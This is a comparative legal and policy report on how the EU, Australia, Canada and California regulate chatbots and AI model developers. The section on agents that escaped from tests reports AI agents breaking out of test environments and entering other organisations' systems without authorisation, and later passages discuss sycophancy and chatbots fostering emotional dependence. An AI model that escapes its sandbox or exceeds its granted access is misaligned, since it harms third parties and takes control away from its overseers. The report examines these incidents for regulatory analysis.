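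Under a narrower interpretation, a related system matters only because of its effect on the designated service. OpenAI would then have to examine how ChatGPT chooses and cites its sources, but perhaps not how it responds to a lonely teenager. Even so, Vermeulen and Lemoine think Article 34 would give the Commission a good view of ChatGPT, because a model's training data and design affect the answers it gives after a search. The broader reading fits the law's aim better, since the risks to minors and mental well-being seem at least as great in conversation as in search. Recital 15 supports the narrower reading, and the Commission has not chosen between the two in its published reasoning.

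### Grok inside X

X was already a very large online platform when Grok's images spread on it, so the Commission could treat the chatbot as part of X's design without having to classify it. The proceedings it opened on 26 January 2026 concern whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the network, and whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before introducing them. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source says that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct people to websites, and that the conclusion would have been different if, like Grok, it had been built into a social network.

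The Commission's case therefore covers the decision to put an image tool on the network as well as the spread of illegal images. But the case concerns X, and the standalone Grok app had no designation of its own when ChatGPT became the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier.

Verfassungsblog estimates that DSA investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, which would put a decision on Grok between mid-2027 and early 2028. It also raises the concern that the Commission is both a political body and the sole enforcer for the largest services, while the US government has threatened trade measures over the EU's technology rules. The Commission could slow a case down for diplomatic reasons, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

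### The AI Act's duties on model developers

Under the AI Act, a developer can have duties before any member of the public uses its model. The Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, apply to anyone who develops such a model and places it on the EU market. These developers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

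Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. This number is a rough proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training starts. A developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below it. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's list of risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

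These obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, the Commission's AI Office has been able to investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines. The fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, half the maximum under the DSA. The AI Office can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

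The AI Act covers some companies that the DSA misses. A developer that sells access to other businesses, or publishes its model's weights, may have no users of its own to count towards the DSA's 45 million threshold. It can still have duties under the AI Act, including for dangers such as cyberattacks that have little to do with website content. OpenAI falls under both laws, and Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* warns that the two sets of duties do not correspond neatly.

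### Agents that escaped from tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A model from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Platform law had little bearing on these incidents because no member of the public had been using the agents.

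The Commission turned to the AI Act. The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

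The main legal obstacle is Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Some lawyers argue that the incidents happened during such testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar interviewed in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), describes the Act as product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market". In his view, experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers against an unreleased model.

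The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, covers a model's "entire lifecycle", which by its account runs from the main pre-training run until the developer retires the model. This makes sense as policy, because an agent can escape before its developer has released anything, but it is harder to reconcile with the wording of Article 2(8). One solution would be to hold a developer responsible for its conduct during development once it has released the model, and to keep the exemption for models that never reach the market. The outcome would then depend partly on which models were in the tests and whether they were already on the market, and the AI Office might have no power over an unreleased model when it caused harm.

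*EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world, but this exception seems to concern trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and these agents were supposed to stay inside. On that reading, a developer that planned a careful real-world trial would have more duties than one whose agent escaped by accident. That perverse result is a good argument for reading the exemption narrowly, though a court might answer that only legislators can fix it.

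The Commission may be able to avoid the question. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents. Soares reports that Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. If the Act required that report, the Commission can hardly think that everything in a test environment is exempt.

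Even if the Act applies, its sanctions work best on products already on sale, because withdrawing an unreleased model from the market achieves nothing. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and was using another. He suggests that regulators clarify which precautions they can demand, which could include limiting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems.

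An amendment to the AI Act in 2026 does not appear to have settled the dispute, since lawyers were still arguing over the research exemption in October. The European Parliament had voted in June, at first reading, on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the Act intended partly to ease the burden on companies that have just outgrown the small-business category (Council of the European Union, 2026). The Commission's original proposal would also have made the AI Office the supervisor of most AI products whose makers trained the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT.

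### Chatbots that fall between the two laws

Suppose a small firm offers a companion app built on a model rented from a large developer. The app does not search the web and its users cannot publish anything, so it is neither a search engine nor a platform under the DSA. The Commission therefore could not designate it even if it had 50 million users. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that storing prompts makes a chatbot a hosting service, the firm would have to let people report illegal content, but it would not have to assess risks to children.

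The AI Act places its duties for AI models on the developer, which must consider large-scale harmful manipulation but may know little about how the app presents the model to a fifteen-year-old. The firm that runs the app must tell users that they are talking to a machine. The Act also bans AI systems that exploit a person's age or use manipulative techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban could apply to the worst companion apps, but it does not require the firm to look for less obvious dangers, as a designated search engine must.

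If the app is defective, people it harms may be able to claim compensation from its manufacturer under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Gori points out that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the company's will. If an agent escaped, a court would have to decide whether it is enough that the company never wanted the escape, or whether the company must show what it did to prevent it.

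## Australia: a residual category that reached AI services

Australian online safety law would cover a companion app that has no web search and does not let users publish anything, though such an app can fall outside both of the EU's laws. The *Online Safety Act 2021* sorts online services into classes, one of which covers the websites and apps that the others omit. The Australian Parliament passed the Act more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has since used that class to write rules for chatbots, image generators and websites that distribute AI models, without waiting for Parliament to amend the definition.

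### The designated internet service

*A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department of Infrastructure, lists the eight classes of service the Act covers, with examples. Seven are fairly specific: social media, search engines, app stores, hosting services, internet providers, makers of devices and operating systems, and "relevant electronic services" such as messaging apps, online games and dating services. The eighth, the designated internet service, is a residual category. Broadly, it covers any service that lets people access material over the internet, or delivers material to them that way, unless it is social media, a relevant electronic service or an on-demand programme service. Despite the name, a service that fits this description belongs to the class without anyone having to designate it.

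A one-to-one chatbot such as Replika fits easily in the Australian class because it sends text to a user over the internet. It makes no difference that a model wrote the text or that no other user will see it. The Department of Infrastructure includes "many generative AI services (including chatbots and image generators)" in the class. The UK's Act covers a chatbot only if it meets one of three narrower definitions. Australia's Act protects people who use a service from Australia even if the provider has no presence there, according to *Key online safety measures and status* (2025), a guide by the law firm HSF Kramer.

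Membership of the class does little by itself to regulate a chatbot. The Act lets people complain about certain harmful material and have it removed, but that remedy suits public posts better than private answers. The preventive duties come mostly from industry codes and standards. According to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), the Commissioner can write a binding standard for part of the online industry if she has first asked for a code and certain other conditions hold.

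### Duties of generative AI services

The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, signed the standard for this class of service in June 2024. It took effect on 22 December, after a period in which Parliament could have disallowed it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*. The standard, eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), mainly covers child sexual exploitation, pro-terror material and extreme violence, along with less extreme material on crime and drugs. It applies to the risk that users will generate such material, as well as find or share it.

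The standard has a category for "high impact generative AI" services. It covers services whose machine learning models people can use to produce material that Australia's classification scheme for films, games and publications would ban or place in its most restricted categories. A service falls outside the category if its controls make the risk of generating such material immaterial. An image generator that can produce pornography is therefore in the category unless it has filters that reliably block it.

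This gives companies a reason to build in safeguards, but each company makes the first judgement about its own filters, and users often find ways around filters. As a partial check, most services outside the standard's ready-made categories must assess their risks and keep a written record, which the Commissioner can demand. Every provider in the class must also notify her of a new feature unless the provider has reasonable grounds to believe the feature will not significantly increase the risk of generating high impact material.

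A general-purpose assistant might be exempt even from the risk assessment. The standard exempts informational websites and apps if users cannot post freely and can chat only with the service itself, for a business, informational or support purpose. The exemption suits a bank's customer service chat, but its wording also fits much of what people do with ChatGPT.

A high impact service must prevent its AI features from generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. It must also test its models regularly for that risk and adjust them in response. The provider must automatically detect child abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs, and make AI-generated output distinguishable, for example by embedding a marker. It must prominently warn users who look for child abuse images that doing so may be a crime. The provider needs enough skilled staff to comply, and if it has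 at least a million monthly users in Australia, it must also invest every year in better detection and prevention.

Some of these duties depend on control over the model. A small firm that rents its model from a large developer cannot inspect the training data and, according to a note in the standard, will have to rely on whatever other measures are available to it. The developer's own duties do not fill this gap. A service that supplies trained models for other businesses to build into their products counts as an "enterprise" service, which the standard places in its lowest risk tier. Its main duty is to notify the Commissioner of risky new features. Reed and colleagues' objection to rules that burden the firm with less control over the model applies here too.

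### Websites that distribute models

The standard also covers the "model distribution platform", a service that makes machine learning models available and lets users upload them. Hugging Face fits this description. Rules about harmful content on websites are of little use here, because the site may host only the model, and users generate the harmful images on their own computers.

The platform's terms of use must require people who upload models to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that anyone will use the models to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If the platform learns that someone has used a model in this way, it must take appropriate action, which can include limiting access to the model. It must also work to deter and disrupt such use and, when the Commissioner asks, report how many models it has found in breach of its terms.

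Suppose a man downloads an image model from a platform and uses it at home to make sexual images of children. The images never reach the platform, and for most purposes eSafety does not treat them as part of the platform's service. But an Australian user who discovers what the model can do may report it, and the platform must investigate. Removing the model will not delete the man's copy, though it will stop others from downloading it there.

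These duties apply to the distributor and reach the developer only through the platform's terms of use. A developer that publishes weights on its own website, where nobody else can upload anything, does not run a model distribution platform. Platforms that let visitors run models on the site itself do not count as high impact generative AI services, so they have no duty to test models regularly, even if visitors can generate the same images as on a service that does have that duty.

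### Age-restricted material and companion chatbots

The 2024 standard does little about a chatbot that discusses sex or extreme dieting with a child, since much of that material is legal for adults. The Commissioner registered nine further codes in 2025, after industry consultation, to deal with such material. Mondaq's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* says they chiefly cover pornography and other high impact material, including self-harm material and simulated gambling. The codes came fully into force in March 2026, and eSafety listed material on suicide and disordered eating among the dangers they address.

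Providers of companion chatbots must now either prevent them from generating sexually explicit material or check users' ages. They must also provide crisis and mental health information. A company that breaches a direction to comply can face a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The codes therefore cover legal material that harms children, which the UK's new power over standalone chatbots probably will not.

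The Commissioner had begun questioning companion companies before the codes fully applied. On 16 October 2025 she sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* explains that the companies had to report how they had met the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations between July and September 2025. The expectations set out what online services should do to keep users safe.

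eSafety published the results in March 2026. None of the four had robust age checks, and they relied on app store ratings or on users to state their own age. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to crisis support when they detected talk of self-harm. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation and did not monitor all their models for harmful material. Chai and Nomi did not report child sexual exploitation material to law enforcement or child protection organisations. In a separate survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 8% had used an AI companion, which the regulator estimates represents about 200,000 children.

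Several of these failings would breach the 2024 standard if the services count as high impact generative AI services, because the standard requires adequate staff and reports to outside organisations. But the notices were meant to gather information, and eSafety announced no penalties with its findings. The companies supplied the information themselves, so the situation could be worse than they described.

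Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and removed chat for under-18s. Chai now requires a subscription to talk to its companions, which may put off children but is not an age check. Nomi committed to further age assurance. Chub AI withdrew from Australia by blocking users there. eSafety welcomed all four responses. Chub AI's withdrawal protects Australian children but leaves the company free to offer the same product elsewhere.

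### The digital duty of care

On 25 November 2026, Parliament went further and passed a digital duty of care law, which makes online services responsible for reducing foreseeable harm in advance. The Senate passed it by 36 votes to 23 with the support of the Greens, a minor party, and the House of Representatives then approved it by 97 to 43. According to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), the minimum safety standards explicitly extend to AI chatbots.

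The duty uses the Act's existing service classes, including the residual one. Under the Department of Infrastructure's May proposals, each provider would assess at least once a year whether its service could cause serious harm, take steps to reduce the risk and check whether those steps worked. A provider would not be liable for each harmful item, though frequent harm could be evidence that its systems were inadequate.

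The House also extended the definition of what harms children to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposed the change and that it does not prohibit children from using chatbots. The classification scheme, by contrast, assesses one item of material at a time. A companion chatbot could tell a lonely fourteen-year-old every evening that her friends do not understand her without sending any message the scheme would restrict.

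The Greens obtained a right for individuals to sue and an increase in the maximum penalty from the government's proposed A$109 million to 5% of global revenue. Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, pointed out that the original plan aimed to prevent harm and gave people already harmed no dedicated right to compensation (university media release, quoted in So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). A right to sue matters for private chatbots because the person harmed may be the only one with a record of the conversation.

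The same Act gives the Commissioner new powers over "nudify" tools. The September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would have let her order an app store to remove a nudify app, or a search engine to remove links to it. These powers would be useful against a maker that ignores her, since she doesn't need its cooperation. In December, Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reported that she could now order the removal or blocking of an app or website whose main purpose or main use is making fake nudes. This power would be hard to use against a general-purpose chatbot such as Grok, even if it produced many such images, because people use it mostly for other things. The duties in the standard and the duty of care are better suited to such a chatbot.

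### Objections to a class this broad

The designated internet service class covers far more than AI. It includes even a café's website, because that site delivers material over the internet. The 2024 standard places ordinary informational sites in the lowest tier and does not require them to do a risk assessment, but they must still keep records of their compliance. Anika Wells, the communications minister, said the new duty would not cover low-risk small businesses, because a café's or bookkeeper's website was unlikely to harm its users. The May proposals provided for exemptions by rule, so someone has to decide what counts as low risk and keep the list up to date.

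The broad scope also worries lawyers for larger companies. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care*, a commentary on the draft law, notes that the risk assessment covered all reasonably foreseeable risks, including those outside the duty, and asks what else a provider is supposed to assess. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that the law would impose disproportionate burdens on American companies. Inman Grant has defended the international reach of her earlier standards, saying in Comms Room's *Preventing harm* that there is "no Australian internet", so companies have to make changes wherever they are headquartered.

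Another objection is that Parliament delegates too much. It wrote a class that covers nearly everything, and the Commissioner then decided which AI services would have serious duties and what those would be. Parliament could have rejected her standard, but it did not draft the AI categories or vote on them as part of a bill. Under the May proposals, the minister, or the Commissioner at the minister's direction, could make rules adding new types of harm. In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the opposition Liberal Party complained that the draft left too much power with the minister and did too little to protect free speech and journalism. The government answered that Parliament could disallow any rule, and that each rule would need a statement of its compatibility with human rights, including freedom of expression.

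Critics also fear that companies will block lawful material to be safe. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, told the Senate that the bill rested on "undefined concepts of harm", as Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reported. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. The government's paper limited the duty to serious harm and required services to consider freedom of expression. The 2024 standard has more specific protections. It excludes public debate and satire from pro-terror material, takes medical, artistic and educational merit into account, and does not require providers to weaken encryption.

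Those protections help less if a company's filters are crude. The standard restricts detailed instruction in unlawful drug use without justification, and a nurse's advice on safer injecting would probably be justified. But a chatbot company cannot easily tell a nurse from anyone else, and may find it cheaper to block the subject. Higher penalties strengthen that incentive, because companies are penalized for harmful answers but rarely for refusing lawful questions.

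The residual category brought AI services within the 2021 Act but did not keep the rest of the law up to date. Much of the Act still dealt with individual items of content after someone complained. The independent review of the Act concluded that the framework had not kept pace with changes online, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026).

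The special rules for generative AI and model distribution may be temporary, because they exist only in the Commissioner's standard. Information Age reports that the new Act supersedes industry codes, while the government's May paper said that existing codes and standards would be a baseline and that the duty might absorb them over time. The paper proposed that the duty start a year after the law passes. A site that distributes models would still be a designated internet service once the duty starts, but unless the new rules carry over the standard's provisions, it may no longer have a specific duty to act when someone reports that one of its models is producing images of child abuse.

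## Canada: OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge shooting and Bill C-34

Australia could write rules for chatbots in 2024 because it already had an online safety regulator and a law broad enough to cover them, while Canada had neither. No Canadian law specified when AI companies had to report a user's threat of violence, so each company set its own policy. In February 2026 Canadians learned how OpenAI had applied its policy to a user who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Four months later the government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a regulator and place duties on chatbot companies. Parliament has not yet passed it.

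### The banned account

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the ChatGPT conversations of Jesse Van Rootselaar. The company's safety staff discussed the messages and decided not to call the police, Osman reported in The Logic (*The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, 2026). OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. OpenAI contacted the police only after the killings.

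OpenAI's policy was to alert the police if it saw an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it concluded that the account did not meet this standard (Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). No Canadian authority had approved the standard or could check how staff applied it. The decision may look worse in hindsight than it did at the time. The Wall Street Journal reported that the messages described scenarios involving gun violence, but their exact content is not public, and people also write such scenarios for novels and games.

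Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa on 24 February to explain the company's safety procedures and its threshold for going to the police. Ministers left disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a single national threshold for reporting threats.

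Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, replied by letter. According to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026), OpenAI would set up a direct contact point for Canadian police and get better at detecting people who return after breaking its rules on violence. Van Rootselaar had a second account, which was discovered after the attack. OpenAI also promised to report threats even if the user named no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. OpenAI said it would have referred the banned account to the police under its new rules.

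Solomon said he still lacked detail. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had made the changes and got no answer. OpenAI still controls the new threshold and could raise it again without asking anyone in Canada.

### How chatbots came into the bill

The government had been trying to regulate online platforms since 2021. Its last attempt, the Online Harms Act of 2024, mainly covered social media and lapsed in January 2025. On 24 February 2026, the day of Solomon's meeting, Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy published *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026), which urged ministers to revive the act and add consumer chatbots. The centre's summary of the brief describes Canada as the only G7 country without a digital safety regulator or online harms legislation, though for the United States it cites only state laws.

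Owen and Hayes wanted chatbot companies to assess risks, publish plans for reducing them and design their products with children in mind, with an independent body enforcing these duties. They cited the Grok images as well as Tumbler Ridge in support. They warned against starting with a duty to report users to the police, which they said would raise constitutional and privacy problems and neglect product design.

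The Department of Canadian Heritage also reconvened a 12-member expert panel on online safety, which includes Owen as well as Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary. The department's questions to the panel revealed a different plan, according to *Ottawa mulls workaround to pass online harms bill without tackling AI* (Patriquin and Osman, 2026). To avoid delaying the bill, the government might leave chatbots out and let cabinet bring rules for them into force later. The United Kingdom was taking much the same approach, creating a power first and consulting on the rules afterwards.

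In the end the government put the chatbot duties in the bill itself, which the culture minister, Marc Miller, introduced on 10 June. Cabinet would still control much of the timing, because the provisions take effect on "a day or days" that it chooses. It could start the duties on social networks first and those on chatbots later.

### Which chatbots and companies the bill covers

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service as an AI system that meets five conditions. It communicates over the internet, and the public in Canada can reach it through a website or app. It answers in a conversational, adaptive and human-like way. It can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, such as friendship, romance or therapy, over repeated use. Neither its developer nor its operator has fully scripted its responses.

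A chatbot can therefore be in scope without searching the web or letting users share anything. Replika clearly fits the definition, and ChatGPT and the standalone Grok app probably do too, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what the company sells it for. A bank's assistant might also fit if it runs on a capable model. Cabinet could exempt systems that serve only a specified purpose.

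Only larger services would automatically have duties. Cabinet would set the user threshold, and it could also designate a smaller chatbot that poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. The European Commission has no such power over small chatbots under the DSA. Operators below the threshold would still have to tell the regulator how many users they have if it asks, which would help it notice when a service has grown. The law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* points out that the precise scope will remain unknown until cabinet drafts the regulations.

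The duties fall on the operator, defined as a person who "through any means" operates a regulated service. If a small firm builds a companion app on a rented model, the firm is an operator. The model's developer probably isn't, because the definition of a chatbot service mentions the system's developer and "the person that operates the system" separately. The words "through any means" leave some room to argue that a developer that hosts the model and controls its filters also operates the service. In *Who controls the chatbot?*, an analysis for the legal news service Law360, Mehta (2026) writes that the answer depends on how the service is built.

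A developer with no consumer product is therefore mostly outside the bill. Publishing a model's weights doesn't count as operating a chatbot, and the public can't reach a model used only within the company. The one provision likely to affect such a developer would let inspectors require "any person" holding a relevant document to hand it over, which could include the developer of a model inside someone else's app.

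The *Online Harms AI Audit*, for which McGill's Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy tested four chatbots, concludes that Canada can regulate the consumer app and the system offered to other developers, but not the model, because companies train it abroad. It calls the bill's focus on the deployed system "likely right" but incomplete, since products inherit a permissive starting point from the layers beneath them. Cohere, a Toronto company that trains models and sells them mainly to businesses, is an exception to the geographic argument.

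Cabinet could extend the bill to new categories of online service without another statute, but only after the minister directs the regulator to study the services and the regulator finds that they pose a significant risk to children. Miller has said he is interested in covering large gaming platforms such as Roblox. The power might also cover an image generator that has no chat function, but its operator would not have the duties on harmful content that chatbot operators have. Unlike Australia's residual category, the power would not cover a service whose main victims are adults.

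### The duty to act responsibly

The bill would give operators of regulated chatbots a duty to act responsibly. Among other obligations, they would have to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content to a user. The bill lists seven kinds of harmful content, including material that incites violence, foments hatred or induces a child to self-harm.

The list avoids some of the United Kingdom's trouble with illegality. Content that induces a child to harm themselves includes content that advocates disordered eating, if in context it could cause a child to develop an eating disorder. The definition does not require proof of the speaker's intent, so it can apply to a chatbot, and it could cover a standalone chatbot's advice on extreme dieting to a thirteen-year-old. The list also includes non-consensual intimate images, including realistic AI-made pictures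 of an identifiable person "nearly nude". The operator's duty begins when the chatbot sends such a picture to the user who asked for it, even if nobody posts it.

The bill also requires operators to reduce the risk that a chatbot will pose as a human, give advice while posing as a licensed professional such as a doctor, encourage suicide or serious violence, or use manipulative techniques to build emotional attachment in a way that may lead a user to withdraw socially or lose touch with reality. The regulator could add other types of behaviour.

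If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must stop the conversation and the service must immediately direct the user to suitable crisis support with a person available at that moment. This might help a desperate person, but it might not have applied to Van Rootselaar, because describing a scenario with guns is not necessarily expressing an intention. Someone determined to attack others can also ignore a helpline number.

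### The Digital Safety Commission

A new Digital Safety Commission, with three to five full-time members appointed by cabinet, would enforce the duties. Each operator would have to give it a digital safety plan that sets out the risks of its chatbot, the measures it has taken and how well they work, and publish most of the plan. The Commission could summon witnesses and order an operator to change its practices. The maximum penalty for a violation would be C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and each day a violation continues would count as a separate violation. An operator that defies an order could face prosecution and a fine of up to C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, though due diligence would be a defence.

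Officials said it could take at least 18 months to get the Commission running before it could use these powers, according to Osman and Patriquin (2026), in *Online harms bill would give new regulator power to slap massive fines*. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, also criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations. One MP defended this by saying that settling everything in the statute would take a 1,500-page bill, a figure Geist finds implausible. In its testimony to MPs, the digital rights group OpenMedia asked for stronger guarantees of the Commission's independence, as Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC*.

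By 5 December 2026 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Miller told the committee he was open to amendments, and the government's majority lets it choose which ones to adopt. The fiercest arguments have been over hate speech and a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Miller said the ban does not cover chatbots because their harms to children are less well understood.

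### The privacy of one-to-one conversations

The bill exempts private messages between people on social media from its duties, but not conversations with chatbots, which are nearly all private. People consult chatbots about their health, relationships and money, much as they might write in a diary. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told Osman that after an atrocity governments always find a reason why seeing personal information serves the public good. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative MP, has proposed her own bill that would cover AI platforms but have a judge decide who may see personal information.

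Owen accepts the concern as legitimate but replies that companies already monitor conversations, without public rules on who sees them or why. OpenAI's staff had read the messages in the Tumbler Ridge case, which supports his point. A law could make this monitoring more accountable without increasing it, and the bill partly does so. It does not require operators to search proactively for harmful content, and the data approved researchers could request excludes the conversations themselves.

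The crisis measures, however, work only if software examines what every user writes. This is less intrusive than sending messages to the police, because the response goes back to the user, but the chatbot provisions do not limit what the company may do with the record. The Commission must keep any conversations it receives confidential only if the operator has agreed with the user to do so, and even then it may disclose them in the public interest. A firmer rule would protect every conversation, regardless of the company's terms of service.

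### Reporting threats to the police

After the shooting, Laidlaw warned in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that legally requiring companies to report every suspicion was "just not workable". The police could not handle the volume, and many of the reports would concern people who had done nothing wrong. If ten million Canadians used chatbots and a company's system wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them over a year, the police would have to find the few real threats among 10,000 reports about harmless people. The government considered a reporting requirement in 2021 and dropped it after strong opposition.

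A narrow duty would produce fewer reports but might change little. Laidlaw thought a legal baseline would probably resemble the policy OpenAI already had, under which it did not report Van Rootselaar. She still wanted lawmakers to try, because she thinks the police should investigate a real safety concern even when the danger is not imminent. Such a law would be hard to write without encouraging companies to report everything to protect themselves.

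For now, Bill C-34 does not require operators to notify the police. The Commission must consult the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the Privacy Commissioner, then issue guidelines on when operators should notify the RCMP. Operators must describe in their safety plans the criteria they use, "if any", and tell the Commission how often they have notified the police. A company that never reports anyone could therefore comply by stating that it has no criteria. Within three years of the provision taking effect, the minister must begin a review that includes a recommendation on whether to make reporting compulsory.

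This is close to Geist's March proposal, which called for transparency instead of police reporting. It would let the public compare companies' thresholds before an attack, which was not possible in 2025, but it would not have required OpenAI to make a different decision about the account.

### Flattery and emotional dependence

Some supporters of the bill think it does too little about how chatbots treat their users. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, said Ottawa would need to go further on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, as Ridder reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L’Allié, founder of the group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effectiveness would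 depend on the details.

The provision on manipulative techniques covers only part of this, because it concerns a user's emotional attachment to the chatbot. It might not apply to a general assistant that agrees with a man's suspicion that his neighbours are spying on him, even though he could still lose touch with reality.

The Commission could fill this gap without amending the bill by adding sycophancy to the list of harmful behaviours. It would first have to publish a draft regulation and hear objections from companies. It would also need a test that separates flattery from ordinary encouragement. Praise for a nervous student's weak essay could be either, and an operator would have to know which to comply.

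## California: one law scoped by product, one by company

Like Canada's bill, California's Senate Bill 243 defines a chatbot by what it can do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, eight months before Ottawa introduced its bill. The California law applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in the state, so its scope is activity-based. Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed two weeks earlier, has a largely entity-based scope. It applies to companies that train the largest AI models and places heavier duties on those with high revenue. Both laws took effect on 1 January 2026.

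### Why the states are acting alone

The United States has no equivalent of Ofcom or the eSafety Commissioner, partly because the First Amendment protects most lawful speech from government interference. A duty on platforms to suppress legal but harmful material would face an immediate court challenge. Section 230, the 1996 safe harbour, also generally protects a platform from liability even after it learns of a harmful post. Congress therefore never built the system of notices and duties that European regulators now supervise.

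Congress came close to changing this in July 2024, when the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act. The bill would have given platforms a duty of care towards children, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, but it has no general power to supervise how online services handle harmful content.

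There is no comprehensive federal AI law either, although several bills are pending. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge these laws in court. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them but dropped it.

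### SB 243 and companion chatbots

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. An operator is anyone who makes a platform with such chatbots available to a user in California. The law has no minimum number of users and no revenue threshold, so a two-person start-up has the same duties as OpenAI.

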